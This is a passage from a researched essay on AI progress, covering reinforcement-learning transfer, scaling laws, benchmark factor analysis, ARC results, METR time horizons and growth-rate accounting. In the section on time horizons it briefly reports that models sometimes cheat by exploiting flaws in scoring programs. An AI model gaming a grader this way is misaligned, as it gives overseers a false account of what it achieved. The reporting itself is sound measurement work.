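If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a more than 99% chance in fifty. If the chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Extra attempts are also only useful if something can pick out the right answer. A program can do this for a proof or a piece of code with good tests, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan.

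Longer reasoning also costs money every time somebody uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once. When a model improves by reasoning ten times longer, the user gets a better answer but at a higher price.

### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

A flexible method can learn many subjects one at a time. Training a flexible model on one subject should also make it better at another, but the evidence for this is mixed.

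In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family and a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming but did not improve it generally.

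To see why, the researchers compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, its 16 solutions used three strategies before training, but afterwards all 16 used binary search. Reinforcement learning had made the model favour strategies that worked on the training problems. Its performance in a new field improves if the field requires those strategies, and gets worse if it requires one that the training made rarer.

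Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huan and others, which found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other fields more widely than training on written solutions did. Cheng and colleagues' own results partly agree. Training on written solutions harmed Gemma on all the tasks outside mathematics, but Qwen gained on some of them. A larger Qwen model had written the solutions, so they may have suited Qwen better than Gemma.

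Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. If it only makes a model more likely to use what it already knows, the original model should match the trained one when given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the trained model did better with one attempt but worse with 1,024, which suggests that it had become more reliable and less varied. But on a planning task called BoxNet, training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that the networks already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard puzzles it strengthened correct moves that the networks had almost never chosen before. It also strengthened some wrong moves.

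These models were small and practised only one or two subjects for a short time. Leading developers can train their models on a far wider range of tasks, so we can't infer from these results how well those models transfer skills between subjects. The results do suggest that transfer is not automatic, and that a model may be capable in many subjects mainly because it was trained on many. A developer who wants a model to do tax law may have to find tax problems whose answers can be checked.

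Forecasting also works better in some fields than in others. When Cheng and colleagues extended their training runs, curves from the first part predicted later results well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most evidence on reasoning techniques came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about how far the gains would extend.

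Developers have also applied the same general method to robots, which are a more demanding case. Their models take in camera images and spoken or written instructions and produce movements. In early 2026, the best of these models could carry out a command such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room. They still handled unusual shapes and unexpected events poorly, while language models were achieving gold-medal scores on mathematical olympiad questions.

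### Diminishing returns and the value of a lower error

Diminishing returns are built into the scaling laws, as Gwern Branwen conceded to Sumner. On Hoffmann's constants, halving the error above the floor a second time takes more than another hundredfold increase in computing power. Branwen's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that the phrase should instead mean results worse than the known power law predicts. This definition is useful for deciding whether a trend has broken, but it doesn't help a company that has to pay for the next model. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, rising to between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation. They warn that companies may cut back if revenue does not follow.

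A better reply is that small reductions in error can matter a great deal. When Henighan's image networks neared the floor, further growth barely lowered their error but kept improving their ability to recognise what was in a picture after some extra training. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online post in a debate about forecasting, makes the same point about text. It says that a model scoring 0.95 on a standard measure of error is a toy, one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.80 is useful, and that nobody could have known this from the numbers alone.

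This also makes the curves much less useful for forecasting what models will be able to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak claim, that error falls along a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as error falls. Researchers can test the weak claim, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute the strong one because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

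A model with clearly lower error can still do worse on some subjects. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on a broad exam, but it scored lower in college mathematics (32% against Gopher's 37%), econometrics and formal logic. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the tests for single subjects are short.

Sceptics have drawn firmer conclusions from this gap and been wrong. An early critique, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". The forecast failed badly for language models overall, but it is harder to judge as a claim about the effect of lower error alone, because the largest gains in mathematical reasoning came after developers added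 reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Running short of text

Hoffmann's advice made the supply of text a bottleneck. One of his group's estimates is that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 27 trillion tokens, and one ten times larger on 292 trillion. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which included more than three passes through its copy of Wikipedia. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether a shortage of good data will force a change of approach.

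Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text, because the model produces its own attempts and can return to the same problems many times. Khatri's longest run used only tens of thousands of problems. But the method needs problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and programming have plenty of these. Developers will find fewer in fields where experts disagree about the right answer, or where it takes years to find out.

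Some researchers think that learning from human text is too limited. Shen and colleagues link this view to a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who predict an "era of experience" in which AI learns mainly by acting and seeing what happens. The usual precedent is AlphaZero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Shen and colleagues reply that language models cannot yet skip human text, because an untrained network could write so many different things that it would almost never earn a reward.

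### One method or several

According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked for progress in new network designs. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, have credited the scaling laws with the move to ever larger models. Besides buying more chips, developers changed what they were scaling several times. They first enlarged the networks, then gave them much more text, then added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

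Changing methods could matter as much as spending more. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, yet did better on a range of tests. Language models also became much better at adding large numbers, without being made bigger, once users prompted them to work step by step.

*To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* objects to explaining progress by pointing at a smooth trend, because a long trend may consist of several S-curves, each of which somebody had to discover, and a chart of the total doesn't show those discoveries. Practical knowledge is also easy to overlook. Drawing on experience of training models, Beren (2026) writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that "bigger is better" is true at some level but leaves out a huge number of details, which practitioners often understand better than theorists. Khatri's results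 support this, since the arithmetic precision in one layer could determine how good a model would ever get.

Still, the inventions have a lot in common. At every stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network, nearly always a transformer, to improve a score. The stages differ in whether the score comes from the next word of a text, an example that a person wrote, or a program that checks an answer. Training with each new source built on what the network had already learned. It therefore seems fair to call deep learning one method for this argument.

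The number of inventions matters more for the speed of progress. Khatri's curves level off within a given recipe, and Hoffmann's become very expensive to follow. Extending one of these curves means assuming only that the present recipe can still produce gains, but expecting the overall pace of recent years to continue also means assuming that researchers will keep finding new recipes about as often as they have so far.

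## Benchmark tests: how general the ability is

Scaling experiments track a network's error, while benchmarks test what a finished model can do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the example of Gemini 3, which had the best score on nineteen different benchmarks in a table Google published when it released the model. Gemini 3 may have had one broad ability that all nineteen tests measured, or nineteen separate abilities that Google had improved at the same time. A better score in mathematics is a reason to expect better work in law or biology if there is one broad ability, but not if there are many separate ones.

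### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have used factor analysis since 1904 to study whether people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. Researchers now apply it to AI, with the models as the people taking the tests. Here are some invented scores for four models:

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Programming | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 35 | 60 |
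| B | 50 | 42 | 43 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 48 | 57 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

A single number per model is almost enough to describe the scores in the first three columns. Model A is 15 points below the average on each test, B is about 5 below, C about 5 above and D 15 above, and these numbers reproduce all twelve scores to within two points. The last column requires a second number for each model, because A and D do well there and B and C do badly.

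Each of these sets of numbers is a factor. The total variation in the table is the sum of the squared distances of all the scores from their column averages, and each factor explains a share of it. Here the first factor explains 78%, the second 21%, and less than 1% is left over. (Strictly, this is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that several of the studies below use.) Even a table of random numbers has a largest factor, so researchers usually run the same calculation on random data and keep only the factors that explain more than the random ones do.

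A factor is a pattern in the scores and need not correspond to anything inside a model. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the comparison with human test-takers as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The method also measures only differences between models. If all four models had scored 5 on a fifth test, the scores on that test would not vary, so the analysis would not show that every model was very bad at it.

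### How much one factor explains

Real benchmark scores look a lot like the first three columns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% in another data set, though up to three factors explained more than would be expected by chance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure was lower, at about 50%.

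The share probably depends a lot on which tests are included, since scores on a few similar tests will correlate more strongly than scores across a large mixed collection. Epoch AI's collection ranged across science questions, programming, competition mathematics and computer games, yet all the main benchmarks counted towards the first factor with fairly similar weights. But few models had scores for every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar cases, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

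Simple correlations show much the same thing. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories nearly as well as on others in the same category.

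Epoch AI also found a second factor, though it was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents, for example operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the lowest was GPT-5.

More factors appear when researchers analyze individual questions instead of total scores. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) sorted 858 questions from six older benchmarks using three factors. The first was mainly about multi-step arithmetic, and the third about resisting common misconceptions. But the researchers chose to use three factors, so this doesn't show that models have exactly three abilities.

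Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because the models tested were released at different times. Epoch AI warns that the correlations are higher when models are years apart, because such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, in a sample of cars from 1920 to 2020, top speed, fuel economy and heater quality would all rise together. A factor analysis would show a "general car quality" factor, even though different engineers had worked on each feature.

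### One ability, or training for every test

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers improve all the abilities at once.

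AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. But early large language models learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then beat specialised programs at one language task after another, as we would expect in the deep world.

Epoch AI leans a little towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic has concentrated on programming agents, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers are also paying heavily for training material from particular industries, which would be odd if training in one field readily improved performance in the others. Epoch AI admits that neither point is strong evidence, since a company might buy such material even if skills did carry over between fields. But the mixed results of the training experiments on transfer also favour the contingent explanation.

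Rapid progress is possible in either world. In the contingent one, though, developers have to invest in every gain on every benchmark, so broad improvement lasts only as long as the investment does. A forecaster who knows that one factor explains 75% of the variation in scores still can't tell whether models will improve in the next field without investment aimed at it.

The obvious check of generality is an unusual test that no developer has trained for. Such a test is hard to set up because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. The closest substitutes are tasks very different from ordinary text and code.

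### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape, and many drugs work by attaching to one. Researchers have relied on specialised networks to design proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design both the shapes and the chains by reasoning and writing code. For one target, the model first proposed how the target and the new protein might fit together, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would allow that fit.

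凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes laboratory tests of 322 small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to attach to five targets. Of these, 35 (10.9%) attached, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design network, had reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences in this round and picked which designs to test, so the 10.9% doesn't measure GPT-6.2's ability alone.

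In a second experiment, the models rewrote the target-binding parts of six existing small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their targets. In a computer-scored test of designing a protein around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2.

These models can design proteins, though their designs are not yet as reliable in the laboratory as those of the best specialised tools. Unlike AlphaFold 3, they can also write a letter. Deep learning's success in separate fields could not establish that a single model can have this kind of breadth.

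### Theoretical physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but doubt any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their own recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

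With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five systems solved 21. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the experts had made the mistakes. The one problem that no system solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, the reverse of the usual task.

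One problem required adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker systems found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra adapted them correctly, so it did more than look things up. Chandra and colleagues also conclude, however, that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Without the web, Astra still solved 46 problems, including some that a person could not have understood without the background paper.

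A calculation with a checkable answer also comes late in a physicist's work. The physicist must first choose a question and turn it into something calculable, and if it proves too hard, find an easier question that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues think current systems are poor at changing direction like this, and that the systems, when asked for new problems, tend to dwell on details a physicist would find dull. These are impressions from using the systems, not measurements.

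### Robots

Controlling a robot is a harder test of breadth, because a language model has to produce movements instead of symbols. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten attempts in rooms it had not seen, with different lighting, layout and task details.

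The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Results varied widely by task. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

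But general models are overtaking specialised ones in robotics too. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. The company also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

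How well a model can control a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. In tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but managed real tasks when they could supervise a controller that engineers had already trained. Some of the models' breadth of ability may therefore come from the software around them.

The laundry result is a real case of the fifth test in the invented example. All the models scored zero, so a factor analysis would have no differences between them to detect. A strong common factor shows that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but they could all still share the same gaps.

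### Easy questions and reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original, and the typical person took about a minute.

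Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

Some of this drop is expected, because small error rates add up over sixteen tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would give it a perfect record on about 70% of the groups (0.978 to the power 16). It actually had a perfect record on 92.4%, so it must get a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Weaker models are less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% when every answer had to be right.

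The errors also cluster by subject. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning doesn't help much with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. This limits how much progress can come from longer reasoning at the time of use, one of the newer ways to improve models.

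People tended to do worse on the types of question that the models did better on. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among people's best types and among the models' worst. Anyone who judges a model as they would a person, by assuming that if it can prove a theorem it can also count objects, will be wrong fairly often.

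The exam probably overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers accepted an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong. People answered 90.8% of the final set of original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and there is no figure for how consistent a person would be over sixteen tries. But for a firm that wants to hand over a process without checking it, an error in the same unexpected place every time may be worse than occasional carelessness.

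### Chollet's objection and the ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a more basic objection to benchmarks. He argues that a high score on a familiar kind of task shows skill, which developers can produce with enough training examples. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. If he is right, a model could master every existing benchmark and still fail at tasks its developers had not prepared it for.

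His ARC tests are meant to measure this ability. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The third version, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning.

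Models did poorly on the games at first. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the problem to the test's official set-up, which discarded a model's earlier reasoning as it played. Keeping that reasoning, and compressing it when it grew too long, tripled GPT-5.6's score. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

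GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its reasoning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand as it discovered them.

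In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the higher score to the set-up (the "harness"). The 37-point gap shows that a score depends on both the model and its set-up. But preserving Astra's reasoning gave it only information about the games that it had worked out itself, and a person playing would also remember the last few moves. The model had clearly improved too. If a change of settings could triple GPT-5.6's score, that score was at most 33% before the change, and Astra scored nearly twice that without it.

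AI systems can now solve most of the grid puzzles too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC Prize competition on December 4, 2026, with a score of 91.25% on the second version of the puzzles. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. The systems have to run offline on limited hardware, so huge computing power can't explain the result.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87% on the puzzles and 76% on the games using a freely available language model. In the games, each agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The model's weights never change in response to the games it is tested on. This is a much more capable form of the ability that impressed Branwen in GPT-3, which could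 learn a task from its input.

These results refute the strong version of Chollet's objection, that language models can only repeat skills their developers trained into them. A weaker version still stands, because a model that learns the rules of a new game within an hour may have had a lot of practice at learning the rules of games. Grid puzzles and small games are now a familiar type of task, and entrants tune their systems for them. Frieder, for instance, also submitted versions with extra reinforcement learning, and credits the high scores to many separate design choices.

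In most jobs, people keep getting better at the same work for months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test closer to this, in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so newer models may do better.

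## Measured trends: how fast models improve, and why

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so researchers can combine them into one index and track it over time. The best-known such index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. On another measure, the length of software task a model can finish has doubled about every four months. Roughly half of the growth behind these gains seems to come from increased spending by developers, who can't keep raising it at that pace for another ten years.

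### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. It uses many benchmarks because any single one soon stops distinguishing between new models, once they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, Epoch AI can use B's results to estimate how A compares with C.

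In the formula, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
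|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A gain of 14 points, about a year's progress, would take a model from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML and from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement can therefore look gradual on one test and sudden on another.

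Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power, so the upward trend is not built into the method. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale has no natural zero, a model at 174 is not 16% better than GPT-5 in any useful sense.

Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5, released fifteen months earlier, would have put the best model at about 167 or 168, so Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of the trend. One model is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because a developer can get ahead of the trend temporarily by training an unusually large model.

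Equal gains on the index multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but they needn't be equally useful. An accountant might gain nothing from ten points and a great deal from the next two, if the model then stops making a mistake she would otherwise have to look for. The index also covers only tasks that people have written benchmarks for. Most of these have clear answers, and developers train their models on similar tasks.

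### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a measure with a more familiar unit. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
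2. Each model attempts every task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are constants for that model. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length. It would complete about 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would also complete 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be only half an hour.

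A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a regular member of the team would probably be quicker.

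GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, about twelve. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 197 days since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit of 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold.

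The growth rate held up fairly well when outsiders recalculated it. A blogger's reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them all too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

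The choice of tasks affects the measured trend more. On METR's older task set, time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, which is 4.6-fold growth a year. The newer set gives almost sevenfold growth a year.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with time horizons by estimating how hard each of 228 tasks was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the 2 to 30 minute range, so part of the fast growth that followed may exaggerate how much models had improved. This doesn't explain the rise from half an hour to twelve hours, because difficulty increases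 fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes.

The test can barely measure the most recent models, because only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable, and Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian note that the human time for 29% of the tasks is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid measurement from its testers. Models also sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

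### Other fields and ordinary work

METR also found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in two fields both double every 129 days, a field where they are a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years and four months.

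But models may not improve at the same rate on work that a program can't mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Exponential growth continued on some other abilities.

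Developers' own records provide a more direct comparison with ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about the tasks their employees give to AI with the METR horizons that forecasters infer from a model's score on the Epoch index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 1, 2026, Naam puts the inferred horizon at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

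This is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a description of office work. METR gives a similar warning, because the models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program mark it. The size of Naam's gap is less certain, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Also, if some of the employees' requests were impossible or badly specified, no model could have reached 80%.

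For a forecast, the growth of the gap matters more than its size, because a constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of less than two years. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap keeps widening, progress on benchmarks will overstate how fast the models themselves improve, as well as their economic effects. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish this trend.

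### How the growth rates multiply

Developers can train a better model by spending more, by getting more computation per dollar, or by using better algorithms. The gains from these multiply. If a developer spends twice as much, on chips that do twice as much computation per dollar, with an algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result, the effect is the same as using eight times as much computation with the old algorithm.

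An estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, published in 2024, is that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The fall in chip prices that Baily and colleagues calculated, 24% a year at a continuously compounded rate, gives a buyer about 1.27 times as much computation for the same money each year. Dividing 4.1 by 1.27 leaves a factor of about 3.2, which must come mostly from developers paying for more chips and running them for longer. If the computing power needed for a given result also halved every eight months, algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8. Together these give:

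| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on training | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Cheaper computation | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| All three | 11.6 | 3.5 |

Because the factors multiply, their doublings add, so each source's contribution can be measured as a share of the total doublings. Spending accounts for nearly half, algorithms for a little over two-fifths and cheaper chips for about a tenth.

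After three years at these rates, a developer would have the equivalent of about 1,560 times as much computing power, or about 46 times as much if spending stayed flat and the other two kept growing. On the Epoch index, 14 points a year is roughly 4 points per doubling of this equivalent computing power, so flat spending would cut progress to around 7 points a year. This calculation is rough because its inputs come from somewhat different periods and it leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which have contributed much of the recent improvement.

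Baily and colleagues use a stricter definition of improvement, which counts only cheaper computation and better algorithms because they deliver more for the same cost. Some products show large gains of this kind. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, produce roughly four times as many tokens per second as the previous design for about the same electricity. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, combined several efficiency methods and performed nearly as well as the best models at a fraction of the cost.

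By this accounting, a little over half of the growth comes from the technology and the rest from investment. But the two are less separate than they appear in the table, because the gains from better algorithms may depend on spending.

### What made algorithms more efficient

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and his co-authors. They estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, which means the required computing power halved about every nine months. An older study of image recognition found slower progress. The computing power needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every fifteen months.

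In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer and swapped individual components, such as the rule for adjusting the weights or the method of tracking word order, for older versions, one at a time. Then they measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same error. For most of the changes, it needed less than twice as much.

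The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate improvements gives a predicted efficiency 21.7 times that of an LSTM, the kind of network many language programs used before transformers, but the measured figure was 7.9. The multiplication in the table above works for independent factors, such as the price of a chip and the number of chips, but two algorithmic improvements may partly fix the same weakness.

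So the small inventions explain very little of the total. Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the computing budgets of 2017, it would have needed about 77 times as much.

The gap grows because the two designs follow different scaling laws. If the error above the floor falls as C^(−m) for the old design and as C^(−n) for the new one, where n is larger than m, then the saving from the new design grows in proportion to

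C^(1 − m/n)

If n were 1.5 times m, for example, a thousandfold increase in computing power would make the saving ten times as large without any further invention.

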